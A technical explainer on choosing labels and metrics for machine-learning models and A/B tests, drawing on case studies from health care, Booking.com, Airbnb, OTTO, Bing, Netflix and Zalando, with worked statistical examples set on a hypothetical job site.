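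American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors, and they use commercial software to find those patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such algorithm at a hospital. It used a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict total medical costs in the following year. The hospital treated the result as a measure of need. The hospital's system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

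The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, and compared the two groups at equal scores. The algorithm looked fair on costs, since at the median score Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995. But it did not look fair on health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients at a given score.

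The health system spent about \$1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to how doctors and patients interact. An accurate forecast of costs therefore underestimated the needs of Black patients.

To measure the size of the problem, the researchers simulated a correction, replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers tested the effect of changing the label in a separate experiment, although people often quote this increase as its result. They trained three new models, each with a different label but the same predictors, on two-thirds of the data and examined the top-scoring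 3% of the remaining third.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

In each of the three outcome columns, the model trained on that outcome performs best. A team that validates on costs will therefore pick the cost model, and a team that validates on chronic conditions will pick the model trained on chronic conditions. Both teams will see a good score, but neither can use it to decide which label is better. Yet the choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the group.

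The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the label to an index of health and cost, keeping the same predictors and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Human review had corrected much less. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that would have been Black if it had enrolled patients with similar scores at random.

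Chronic conditions are a better label than costs here, but they depend on diagnoses, so they may undercount illness in people who seldom see a doctor. They also measure need, while the programme is supposed to help those who would benefit most. The health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most, and testing that would take an experiment.

The job site could run the same kind of check. Suppose the model accurately predicts a 5% chance of an application for both nursing and driving vacancies. If employers reply to 40% of the nursing applications and 10% of the driving applications, nursing vacancies lead to four times as many replies as driving vacancies with the same predicted chance of an application. The ranking score would not show this difference, but the team could find it with reply data for only a sample of vacancies.

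### Changing the prediction problem

*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) reports lessons from about 150 models at the travel site Booking.com, which treats choosing the label as part of the design work. Before any modelling, a team turns a business idea into a defined prediction problem and considers whether solving that problem well would serve the idea.

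The same idea can lead to different modelling problems. To help travellers with flexible dates, a model could predict how many other dates a user is considering, or the probability that the user will change dates. The choice also affects how the team collects its data, as Motohashi (2019) points out in slides on *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*. In another case, a Booking.com team switched from inferring guests' preferences from clicks to inferring them from the text of their reviews. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* reports that the best problem is often not the first to come to mind, and that changing the problem is a very effective way to add value.

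This evidence comes from projects that succeeded, so a team can't use it to estimate how often changing the problem fails. It is consistent with the health-care study, in which changing the label made a large difference with the same data and training process. Scores on different labels also aren't comparable. If one model has an AUC of 0.80 for predicting clicks and another has 0.72 for predicting good reviews, the team can't tell from those scores which is better for guests. It has to compare the models on a third measure, usually in a live test.

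### How held-out data differ from live use

Even with a good label, the job site's logs contain applications only for vacancies that the old ranking displayed. Users look mainly at the top of the list, so a vacancy logged as ignored may have been too far down for anyone to notice. A new model can therefore get a high ranking score by ordering vacancies much as the old one did, while a model that would promote a good but rarely shown vacancy gets little or no credit for it.

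Labels can also arrive late. Booking.com has models that predict whether a guest will leave a review, and the answer may come months after the prediction. Suppose the job site marks a vacancy as ignored if the user hasn't applied within a day. Managerial vacancies have a true application rate of 3%, but half the applicants take longer than a day to write a covering letter. Temporary vacancies have a true rate of 2%, and all the applicants apply within a day. The logged rates are then 1.5% for managerial vacancies and 2% for temporary ones, which reverses the true order. A model that learns the wrong order will score better on held-out data labelled with the same one-day limit than one that learns the true order.

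While waiting for labels, Booking.com teams look at the distribution of a classifier's outputs. For a two-class model, a smooth histogram with two clear peaks suggests that the model separates the classes, while other shapes can reveal a defect early. But a model can separate two groups cleanly and still be wrong about which is which, so passing this check doesn't show that a model is good.

Deploying a new model also changes how users and employers behave. If a better ranking sends hundreds of people to the same ten vacancies, those employers may close their listings sooner or stop replying, and users may then apply less. No split of the old log contains this reaction. Some of it may take months to appear, so short live tests may miss it too.

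### Inverse-propensity weighting

One part of this difference has a statistical remedy. If the old system chose at random what to show, with known probabilities, a team can reweight the log to estimate how a new system would have done. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, give the standard estimator. For $n$ logged visits, let $x_i$ be what the site knew about visitor $i$, $a_i$ the vacancy it showed and $r_i$ the outcome. Then

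$$\hat V(\pi_{\text{new}})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i ,$$

where $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability that a system shows vacancy $a$ to visitor $x$. An outcome counts for more if the new system would show that vacancy more often than the old one did.

Suppose the job site fills its top position with one of three vacancies and has logged 1,000 visits by similar users.

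| Vacancy | Old chance of being shown | New chance | Logged visits | Applications | Weight | Weighted applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80% | 20% | 800 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Driver | 10% | 50% | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Cook | 10% | 30% | 100 | 8 | 3 | 24 |

The old system got 58 applications, or 5.8 per 100 visits. The weighted total is 84, so the estimate for the new system is 8.4 per 100. The nursing vacancy got the most applications, so a plain count would have favoured it, even though visitors who saw the driving vacancy were twice as likely to apply.

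The method works because the old system's probabilities cancel. The driving vacancy appears in the log with probability 0.1, and its weight is 0.5/0.1, so on average it contributes 0.5 times its application rate, as it would under the new system. The same holds for the other two vacancies.

The cancellation requires that the old system had some chance of showing everything the new one might show, a condition called common support. Most ranking systems don't meet it because they always put the highest-scoring vacancy first. To meet it, the site would have to add some randomness and record the probabilities, which means users would sometimes see a worse list. This is much harder for whole lists, since ten vacancies have over 3.6 million possible orders and nearly all of them will be missing from any log. Teams therefore need further assumptions, for example about how likely users are to look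 at each position.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. In the example, chance would typically shift the estimate by about 1.8 applications per 100 visits, twice the error from showing the new ranking live to 1,000 visitors. If the old system had shown the driving vacancy 1% of the time instead of 10%, with the nursing vacancy making up the difference, the weight would be 50 and the typical error about 5 per 100. An estimate of 8.4 would not be very useful with an error that large. A team can instead use a model to predict the outcomes of the missing choices. This is less noisy, but biased if the model is wrong. "Doubly robust" estimators combine both methods.

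Weighting corrects only for the old system's choices. The weighted estimate has the same error as an ordinary validation score if the label is wrong, late applications are missing, or users would respond differently to the same vacancy after the launch.

### Offline gains and business gains at Booking.com

Bernardi and colleagues checked whether better offline scores had led to better business results. Each comparison paired a model that had already proved valuable in a randomised trial with a new model for the same task. They measured the relative change in an offline score and then the relative change in a business metric when a randomised trial compared the two models. The offline score was AUC for classifiers and mean reciprocal rank for rankers. Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the position of the first relevant item, so it is 1 if that item always comes first and 0.5 if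 it always comes second.

Bernardi and colleagues compared 23 pairs of models and found a correlation of about −0.1 between the change in validation score and the change in the product metric. They concluded that offline performance is "just a health check".

With 23 pairs, the usual approximation gives a 90% confidence interval for the correlation from about −0.44 to 0.26, which is compatible with a moderate negative relation, no relation or a weak positive one. Noise in the trials also pulls the correlation towards zero. If chance accounted for half the variation in the measured business effects, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35. A strong positive relation across these pairs is unlikely, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected.

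The comparisons are also not a random sample. Every old model was already a success, so the easy gains had probably gone. Teams seldom run live tests of a model that looks much worse offline, which removes the comparisons where the score would be most informative. The data also combine different tasks and two scores, and a 1% gain in AUC on one task may not be worth the same as a 1% gain on another. The result does show that a team at Booking.com could not assume that a higher score meant more business. It doesn't show that offline scores are useless for rejecting bad models, or that no single product there had a reliable score.

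*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* suggests four possible causes, which call for different checks:

- Earlier models may already have captured most of the available value. In that case, successive live tests of the same product should show shrinking gains while the offline score keeps rising.
- The old and new models may agree so often that few users see any difference. The team can measure this before launch by running both models on the same requests.
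- The new model may be better at a proxy such as clicks without producing more bookings. Motohashi gives the example of recommendations that do nothing except attract clicks. A live test that records both metrics will show this, although the team still has to decide which one should determine the launch.
- Very accurate predictions may unsettle people, an effect that Bernardi and colleagues call the uncanny valley and illustrate with a recommender of travel destinations. This is the hardest cause to confirm from numbers, and interviews with users may be more helpful.

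A model with a better offline score can also make the product worse by slowing it down, since offline scores usually ignore speed. In one Booking.com experiment, engineers added an artificial delay and found that increasing latency, the time users wait for a response, by about 30% reduced conversion by about 0.5%. A more complex model that raised conversion by 0.4% through better recommendations but increased latency by 30% would therefore slightly reduce conversion overall. Booking.com has continued to work under tight latency limits as its use of models has grown. By 2024, its platform ran more than 480 models with a latency below 20 milliseconds, according to InfoQ (2026).

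A test with three groups can separate the effect of the model's predictions from the effect of the delay it adds. The first group gets pages without any call to the model. For the second, the site calls the model and waits for the answer but doesn't use it. The third gets pages that use the answer. Comparing the first two groups shows how much harm the delay does, and comparing the last two shows how much the predictions help. If the delay cancels the gain from the predictions, the engineers should make the model faster instead of looking for a more accurate one.

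### Better agreement at Airbnb and OTTO

Other companies have had more success with offline scores. *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (Haldar et al., 2019) describes how Airbnb replaced older ranking methods with neural networks. The first large gain in bookings from this work came when the team trained a network to improve NDCG using LambdaRank, which trains on pairs of listings and weights each pair by how much swapping the two would change NDCG. In that launch, fitting the loss to the validation metric also helped the product. However, one team's account of launches that worked can't show how reliably a gain in NDCG leads to more bookings.

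*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* describes an experiment by the German retailer OTTO to test whether better validation scores led to better results in its own shop. Comparing many separately trained models would have been expensive, so the team trained a single adjustable recommender, with one loss for predicting clicks and another for predicting orders. During training, the team repeatedly drew random weights for the two losses, gave the weights to the model as an input, and minimised the weighted sum. After training, engineers could change the balance between clicks and orders by changing that input.

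In 2024, the team randomly divided users into five equal groups, each with a different balance, and ran the test for two weeks. Each group produced about 5.3 million impressions. The team compared the live results with two offline metrics. Recall@20 is the share of test clicks in which the clicked item was in the model's top 20. Order density is the share of those top-20 clicks that ended in an order. If 400 of 1,000 clicked items were in the top 20 and users ordered 20 of those 400, recall is 0.4 and order density is 0.05. Multiplying the two gives 0.02, the share of all test clicks in which the model ranked the item in its top 20 and the user ordered it.

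| Offline metric | Live metric | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Click-through rate | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | 1.26 | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.04 |

A 1% rise in recall was associated with about 0.9% more clicks per impression and 0.2% fewer orders per click. The extra clicks outweighed the lower conversion, so the settings that favoured recall led to more sales.

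This is much more precise than the Booking.com result, but it covers a narrower kind of change. All five groups used the same network, and order density fell as recall rose. Any other quantity that rose or fell steadily across the five settings would also have predicted the live results, so the experiment can't show that recall itself was responsible, or that a new network with higher recall would get the same benefit. There were also only five distinct offline values, however many impressions each group had. A regression that treats every impression as independent tends to make the intervals too narrow, because one user can account for many impressions.

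For systems with only one training loss, the OTTO team proposes adding a "distortion loss" that pushes the model to score all items equally. The job site could add this loss to produce a few slightly worse rankings, serve them to users, and see whether applications fall. If applications don't fall, the ranking score is a poor guide to the product. If they do, the score is useful at least for detecting a worse model, though improving it further might not increase applications if users already find the vacancies they want.

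The two companies' results are compatible because Booking.com compared different models on tasks where earlier models had already succeeded, while OTTO varied one model along a known trade-off. A team that wants to know whether offline gains predict live effects in its own launches has to record each offline gain and the matching live effect, including for launches it cancelled. It needs about 29 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3.

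### Testing only where the models disagree

An ordinary A/B test wastes much of its traffic if the new model is similar to the old one. Users who would get the same result from either model can't contribute to the treatment effect, but differences in their behaviour still add noise. Booking.com addresses this by comparing the groups only on cases where the two models disagree.

Motohashi gives an example in which the current model is wrong in 20% of cases. A new model corrects half of those errors, or 10% of all cases, but makes new errors in another 5%. If the only possible outputs are yes and no, the two models disagree on 15% of cases. The new model is right in two-thirds of these and the old model in one-third. In the other 85%, users get the same treatment whichever group they are in.

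Suppose these are the job site's reminder models, and a correct decision makes a user 6 percentage points more likely to apply than a wrong one. Among users on whom the models disagree, suppose 8% apply under the old model. The new model is right for an additional third of these users, which raises their application rate by 2 points to 10%. Because the models disagree on only 15% of users, the gain over all users is 0.3 points. If the remaining users also apply at a rate of 8%, the two designs need the following numbers of users for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

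| Design | Effect to detect | Cases analysed per group | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.3 points | 133,000 | 133,000 |
| Disagreements only | 2 points | 3,300 | 22,000 |

The required sample is proportional to the variance of the outcome divided by the square of the effect. Including users for whom the models agree makes the average effect $1/0.15$ times smaller, so the test needs about $1/0.15^2$, or 44, times as many cases. But the models disagree for only 15% of users, so restricting the test to disagreements reduces the number of users needed by a factor of only about $1/0.15$, or 6.7. The reduction in the table is slightly smaller because the application rate, and so the variance, is a little higher where the models disagree.

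The site has to use the same rule in both groups to identify requests on which the models disagree. It runs both models on each request, records whether their answers differ, and shows the answer from the model assigned to that user. Comparing users whose result changed under the new model with everyone under the old one would be a serious mistake, because the two sets of users would differ in more than the model they were assigned. Running both models can slow the page, so some teams log the inputs and run the unassigned model later.

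This test measures the effect only where the two models disagree. The job site should report a gain of 2 points for 15% of users, or 0.3 points overall, because reporting 2 points alone would exaggerate the value of the launch. Effects can also carry over to times when the models agree. A reminder on Monday may affect what a user does on Wednesday, so the analysis should include everything users do after the models first disagree about them.

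Counting disagreements before the test helps the team decide whether to run it. If the new model disagrees with the current one on only 3% of cases, the gain cannot exceed 0.18 points, even if the new model is right every time they disagree. The method is less helpful for ranked lists, because two rankings nearly always differ somewhere. Counting only the lists whose top five vacancies differ will exclude some real effects lower down, but most users may never look there.

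The same principle applies when only some people are eligible for a feature. If a model recommends attractions to families, including solo travelers just adds noise, so the test should assign and compare only families.

### Using offline evaluation inside an A/B test

Two recommenders that choose partly at random can agree to a degree. For example, one might show a vacancy with a probability of 50% and the other might show the same vacancy with a probability of 10%. Konishi and colleagues extend the idea to such systems by applying inverse-propensity weighting to the data from the A/B test itself.

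In a simulation of two fairly similar algorithms, comparing the average outcomes of the two groups in an A/B test picked the worse algorithm 27.5% of the time. Using inverse-propensity weighting to estimate both algorithms' performance from one algorithm's log picked the worse one only 9.1% of the time, even though each estimate was less precise. Both estimates came from the same visits, so they tended to be too high or too low together, and much of the error cancelled in the difference between them. The averages in an A/B test come from separate groups, so they have no such shared error to cancel.

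The weakness of inverse-propensity weighting is that its weights become very large when the algorithms are dissimilar. Konishi and colleagues avoid this by imagining a third algorithm between the two. They use group A's data to estimate the difference between algorithm A and the middle one, and group B's data to estimate the difference between the middle one and algorithm B. They then derive the middle algorithm that minimises the main part of the variance. With it, the estimated gain of the new system over the old one is the sum of the two groups' average outcomes, after multiplying each outcome by

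$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)+\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)} .$$

This weight lies between −1 and 1. It is zero for a choice that both systems make equally often. If neither system uses randomness, the weight is 1 or −1 where they disagree and zero where they agree, so the method becomes the disagreement-only test.

For the three vacancies in the earlier table, the weights are −0.6 for the nurse, 0.67 for the driver and 0.5 for the cook. Suppose the site shows each system to 1,000 visitors and gets exactly the expected numbers of applications.

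| Vacancy | Weight | Applications, old system | Applications, new system | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −0.6 | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| Driver | 0.67 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Cook | 0.5 | 8 | 24 | 16 |

The weighted total is 26, a gain of 2.6 applications per 100 visitors. The plain averages, 8.4 and 5.8, differ by the same amount. But the typical chance error falls from about 1.1 to 0.7 per 100, so the test would need only about 40% as many visitors for the same precision.

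Konishi and colleagues tested the method on KuaiRec, a dataset from a video app that records how much 1,411 users watched of each of 3,327 videos. Because the dataset covers every combination of user and video, they knew which algorithm was better. They simulated 10,000 A/B tests for each setting. Comparing averages required 350 to 400 observations to reduce the rate of wrong choices to 5%, while the new method required 100 to 200.

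These tests used simulated responses, not live users. In the simulation, a user's response to a video depends only on the user, the video and random noise, so no response arrives late and nobody changes their habits when the recommendations change. The results therefore show that a team can get more information from an A/B test, but not that offline data can replace one. Each simulated visit also involved a single video, which avoids the difficulty with whole lists. To use the method, a site has to log both systems' probabilities for every choice it shows, including those of the system the user wasn't assigned to.

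## Choosing the metric that decides experiments

Before running an A/B test, a team has to decide which metric will determine whether the new version is better. The natural choice is the north star metric, by which the organisation judges success, but a single test rarely produces a detectable change in it. A proxy metric responds more readily, but it may improve while the north star metric gets worse.

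Suppose the job site's north star is the share of visitors who get hired (0.2%) and its proxy is the share who apply (8%). For an 80% chance of detecting a 5% relative improvement, a test needs about 72,000 visitors per group if it measures applications and about 3.1 million if it measures hires. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2023) describes the standard practice at large technology companies as testing for one to two weeks on a small amount of traffic. Few sites could measure hires that way. Running the test longer doesn't always help. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that for several key metrics at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, the confidence interval for the percentage effect did not narrow as a test went on.

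A good proxy is sensitive, meaning that a test of ordinary size can detect effects on it, and aligned, meaning that changes that truly raise it tend to raise the north star metric too. These qualities often conflict. For example, clicks on vacancies are more sensitive than applications but less aligned with hires.

### A fault that raised queries and revenue

Bing once ran a test in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. Bing's executives had set query share and revenue per search as long-term goals, so the bug looked like a great success on the closest available measures.

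Kohavi and colleagues explain that users who got poor results had to search again, and that the advertisements became more relevant by comparison. They expect these users to switch to a competitor over time, but a short test ends before that happens. The product metric can therefore stop tracking the organisation's longer-term success without the test showing it.

Splitting the query count into factors exposes the error:

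$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}} .$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so only sessions per user and queries per session can change with the new version. A better version should raise sessions per user, because satisfied users come back, and should usually lower queries per session, because users find answers sooner.

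As an invented example, suppose users of the normal version have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total. Users of the faulty version have 9.8 sessions with 2.25 queries each, or about 22 in total. Total queries rise by about 10%, even though people come back less often and need more queries per session.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of its decision criterion. Queries per session is harder to use because it can fall when users give up, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend reducing it only if users still complete their tasks. They also advise against using revenue per user without constraints on engagement. Their approach assumes that a better experience eventually brings in more users, an effect that an A/B test can't measure.

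The job site could split its north star metric in the same way, into two factors: applications per visitor and hires per application. A ranking that sends people to unsuitable vacancies might raise applications per visitor, because users who get no replies keep applying. A single test may have too few hires to measure hires per application, but employers' replies per application would give an earlier warning.

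### Weighting the proxy and the north star

Often a team can observe the north star during the test, but only with a lot of noise. It then has two estimates of whether the new version is better, and they may disagree. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes combining them into one score,

$$\hat Z=a\hat P+(1-a)\hat Y ,$$

where $\hat P$ and $\hat Y$ are the estimated effects on the proxy and the north star. The team launches the new version if the score is significantly above zero. It chooses the weight $a$ to maximise the total true effect on the north star of everything it launches, over many tests.

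The best weights depend on these quantities:

- $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of true effects. It describes how much the true effect on each metric varies from one tested change to another, and how closely the effects on the two metrics move together.
- $\Omega$ is the covariance matrix of the metrics across individual users. With $n$ users in each group, the sampling noise in the estimated effects has covariance $2\Omega/n$.
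- $\Gamma$ is the north star's column of $\Sigma$, which contains the covariance of each metric's true effects with those on the north star.
- $z$ is the number of standard errors above zero that the team requires for a launch.

Chou shows that, for sufficiently large tests, the best weights are approximately

$$A\propto\big(\Sigma+(1+z^2)\,2\Omega/n\big)^{-1}\Gamma ,$$

scaled to add up to 1. If any weight comes out negative, the team drops that metric and recalculates the rest. The noise term acts as a penalty on metrics that vary a lot between users compared with how much product changes move them. A stricter launch threshold increases the penalty, which favours the more precise metric. As the test grows, the penalty shrinks to nothing, and all the weight moves to the north star.

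In Chou's main simulation, with the proxy first and the north star second,

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.08\\0.08&0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Omega=\begin{pmatrix}25&8\\8&16\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=1.645 .$$

The true effects have a correlation of 0.8, so the proxy is well aligned. With 1,000 users per group, a typical true effect on the proxy is 4.5 times its standard error, while a typical true effect on the north star is only 0.56 times its standard error. Since $1+z^2$ is about 3.706, the matrix to invert is

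$$\begin{pmatrix}1+3.706\times0.05&0.08+3.706\times0.016\\0.08+3.706\times0.016&0.01+3.706\times0.032\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.1853&0.1393\\0.1393&0.1286\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the inverse by $\Gamma=(0.08,\,0.01)$ gives weights in the ratio 12.5 to 1, or about 93% for the proxy and 7% for the north star. With 10,000 users per group, the noise terms are a tenth as large and the proxy's weight falls to about 21%.

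The same model gives the expected results of each launch rule. In the table, the possible gain is what a team would get by launching every version that truly improves the north star and no others. A false launch is one in which the version has no true effect on the north star.

| | 1,000 users per group | 10,000 users per group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gain, north star only | 17% | 63% |
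| Share of possible gain, proxy only | 73% | 79% |
| Share of possible gain, blend | 73% | 84% |
| Chance of a false launch, north star only | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of a false launch, proxy only | 28% | 42% |
| Chance of a false launch, blend | 28% | 27% |

Under the proxy-only rule, false launches become more common as tests grow, because adding users makes the estimate of the proxy effect more precise without improving the proxy's alignment with the north star. A version with no effect on the north star can still have a real effect on the proxy, and in this simulation that effect is positive half the time. A small test misses many of these positive effects, but a large one detects nearly all of them, so the chance of a false launch approaches 50%. Chou finds the same pattern at every correlation simulated except a perfect one.

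The blend is much better than the proxy alone at 10,000 users, but a team using it would still launch about a quarter of the versions that have no effect on the north star. The method allows this because launching those versions doesn't reduce the total gain. A team that has to maintain every feature it launches may want a stricter rule.

The weight of 21% also understates the proxy's influence, because typical true effects in this simulation are ten times as large on the proxy as on the north star. If each metric were measured in units of its own typical true effect, the proxy's weight in the same blend would be 73%. Comparing weights between metrics with different units can therefore be misleading.

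Chou applied the method to 15 tests with 50 treatment arms at Netflix, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star metric. About 60% of the arms had a statistically significant effect on clicks, and about 25% had one on plays. At the median size of about 5 million users per arm, the best blend was 52% clicks and 48% plays. Below about 2 million users it was all clicks, and at 25 million it was about 90% plays.

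The blend had the highest expected return at every size in the data, and clicks alone always did better than plays alone. But these returns are predictions from a model that assumes normally distributed effects and was fitted to the same 15 tests, so they don't show that the blend would have made better decisions on new tests. Plays are also only this programme's north star metric, and the results don't show whether more plays keep people subscribed.

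Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, also find that the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Chou adds that a good proxy makes it worthwhile to run more, smaller tests, while a poor one calls for fewer, larger tests. This assumes that the ideas tested in the additional tests are as good as the existing ones.

### Noise that the two metrics share

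The formula needs the covariance of true effects, but a team only has estimates from past tests. Regressing the estimated north star effects on the estimated proxy effects across those tests can mislead because both estimates in each test come from the same users.

Placebo tests show the problem. The team takes the users from a past test, ignores which version they saw, and randomly splits them into two new groups. Because the split is random, the true effect on every metric is zero. But by chance one group will contain slightly more of the keen job seekers, who both click more and apply more. If the team repeats this for hundreds of past tests and plots the difference in applications against the difference in clicks, the points will slope upwards even though nothing had any effect.

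With the simulation values above, the slope across placebo tests is $8/25=0.32$, while the slope for true effects is only $0.08/1=0.08$. Real tests mix the two:

$$\text{fitted slope}\approx\frac{\Sigma_{PY}+2\Omega_{PY}/n}{\Sigma_{PP}+2\Omega_{PP}/n} .$$

With 100 users per group, this gives 0.16, twice the true slope. Adding more tests of the same size would not help, because each contains the same kind of noise. Such small tests are unusual, but if the true effects were a tenth as large, the same error would occur with 10,000 users per group.

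The fitted slope can even have the wrong sign. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the example of clickbait. People who click more may also buy more, but making headlines more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases. If the covariance of true effects were −0.08, the fitted slope with 100 users per group would be about +0.05. A team that trusted this slope would adopt clicks as a proxy for purchases and favor changes that tend to reduce purchases.

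Bibaut and colleagues found the distortion in Netflix's records. They took 96 treatment-control comparisons and reduced each to a smaller random sample of users. The fitted slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% larger with 1 million users than with 15 million. The true effects were the same in both cases, so the difference came from noise.

Splitting each past test into two random halves removes the shared noise. The team estimates the proxy effect from one half and the north star effect from the other. Because the halves contain different people, an unusually keen group in one half doesn't affect the estimate from the other, so the covariance between the two estimates comes only from true effects. The team also has to estimate the variance of the proxy effects by comparing the halves, because noise in the variance from a single half would make the slope's denominator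 too large and the slope too small. Swapping the halves, repeating the calculation and averaging the two results makes better use of the data.

Bibaut and colleagues describe two related methods. The jackknife multiplies each user's contribution by an effect estimated from everyone else, so it avoids halving the sample but takes more computation. The other method estimates $\Omega$ from many users and subtracts $2\Omega/n$ from the observed covariance. It is quick, but it assumes that the relationship between the metrics across users is much the same in every test. This second method reduced the median error in the Netflix covariance by about 63%, taking the corrected value from the full-size tests as the truth.

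The correction isn't always important. When Chou split the 15 Netflix tests, the slope between clicks and plays hardly changed. A correct slope also doesn't make the proxy complete, since a change may affect the north star without going through the proxy. For example, the job site could get more people hired by passing applications on to employers faster, without increasing the number of applications.

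Splitting each test's data also helps in judging a launch rule across many tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) proposes estimating the total effect a rule would have had on the north star if it had decided every past test. It uses one part of each test's data to choose the winner and another to measure the gain, because using the same data for both would exaggerate the gain.

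### Shared noise and the ranking of proxies

*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) questions whether a team should always remove this noise, because choosing a proxy means ranking the candidates, which is a different task from estimating each one's covariance accurately. A bias that favours good candidates may not harm the ranking and may even improve it.

In one of the paper's examples, candidate A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the north star and candidate B has 0.8. Their shared noise adds 1.0 and 0.4, so the observed values are 2.0 and 1.2, which rank the candidates correctly, with a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the noise keeps the order correct on average but reduces the gap to 0.2. The random error from the limited number of past tests stays the same, so the team would need 16 times as many tests to rank the two candidates as reliably as before.

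The argument depends on whether better proxies have more shared noise. Provenzano checked this with 262 tests and 69 candidate proxies at Zalando, an online retailer, using short-term profit as the north star. The ranking by shared noise correlated at 0.65 with a ranking by agreement between split halves. In simulations based on these records, the uncorrected method put 82% of pairs of candidates in the right order. Correcting only for the proxy's own noise raised this to 85%, while one method that removed all the shared noise got 64%. The corrections used the exact noise covariance, so estimation error did not reduce their accuracy. When Provenzano set the shared noise to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected method fell to 60%.

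The results on real tests are in the same direction but much less certain. Provenzano ranked the candidates on half of the tests and measured the gains from using them on the other half. The uncorrected ranking had an average correlation of 0.25 with those gains, compared with about 0.12 for the two heaviest corrections, but no single difference was statistically significant. A ranking based only on how the metrics correlate across users, without any treatment effects, had a correlation of 0.30. This suggests that the past tests contained little usable information about which proxy was best.

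There are good reasons for that at Zalando. Only about 10% of the variation in measured north star effects came from true effects, and a few tests dominated the results so strongly that the 262 tests provided about as much information as ten equally informative ones. In addition, most of the 69 candidates were combinations of the same 14 metrics. Among those 14 alone, the correlation between shared noise and split-half agreement was 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

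The argument is sound for choosing from a list when past tests are few or noisy, but it needs evidence that the shared noise favours good proxies. The noise can also favour a bad one. A clickbait metric would rise in the ranking because it is strongly related to purchases across users. The job site should therefore compare the two rankings on its own split tests, as Provenzano recommends. If the rankings broadly agree, the site can use an uncorrected or lightly corrected one to make a shortlist. It still needs a corrected covariance to calculate blending weights, because those depend on the size of the covariance as well as the order of the candidates.

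The final evaluation also has to exclude shared noise. When Provenzano used the same customers to decide on a launch and to measure its gain, the uncorrected ranking's score rose from 0.25 to 0.56. In a simulated placebo check with every true effect set to zero, this mistake produced an apparent gain for all 69 candidates.

### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric is one that a new version doesn't have to improve but must not make much worse. It protects against harm that the deciding metric doesn't measure. In the earlier app-install example, daily active users served as a guardrail, and the 5% drop stopped the launch.

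Bing (2013) describes a test of extra site links in advertisements, meant to raise revenue per user without reducing engagement. The first version raised revenue but worsened the engagement metrics, probably because the links took up more of the page. The team then reduced the average number of advertisements per query. The revised version still increased revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year, with no overall harm to users on the engagement metrics. The engagement guardrail led to a better design, which is more useful than just blocking the launch.

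Teams often launch a change whenever the guardrail shows no statistically significant drop. This lets harmful changes through, because a small test will hardly ever show a significant drop. It is safer to choose the largest acceptable drop in advance and launch only if the confidence interval excludes anything worse. Suppose the job site will accept a fall of up to 1% in return visits, and a test estimates a fall of 0.3%. If the 95% interval runs from −0.8% to +0.2%, the new version passes. If it runs from −1.8% to +1.2%, the drop is again not significant, but a fall of more than 1% is still quite possible, so the team needs more data.

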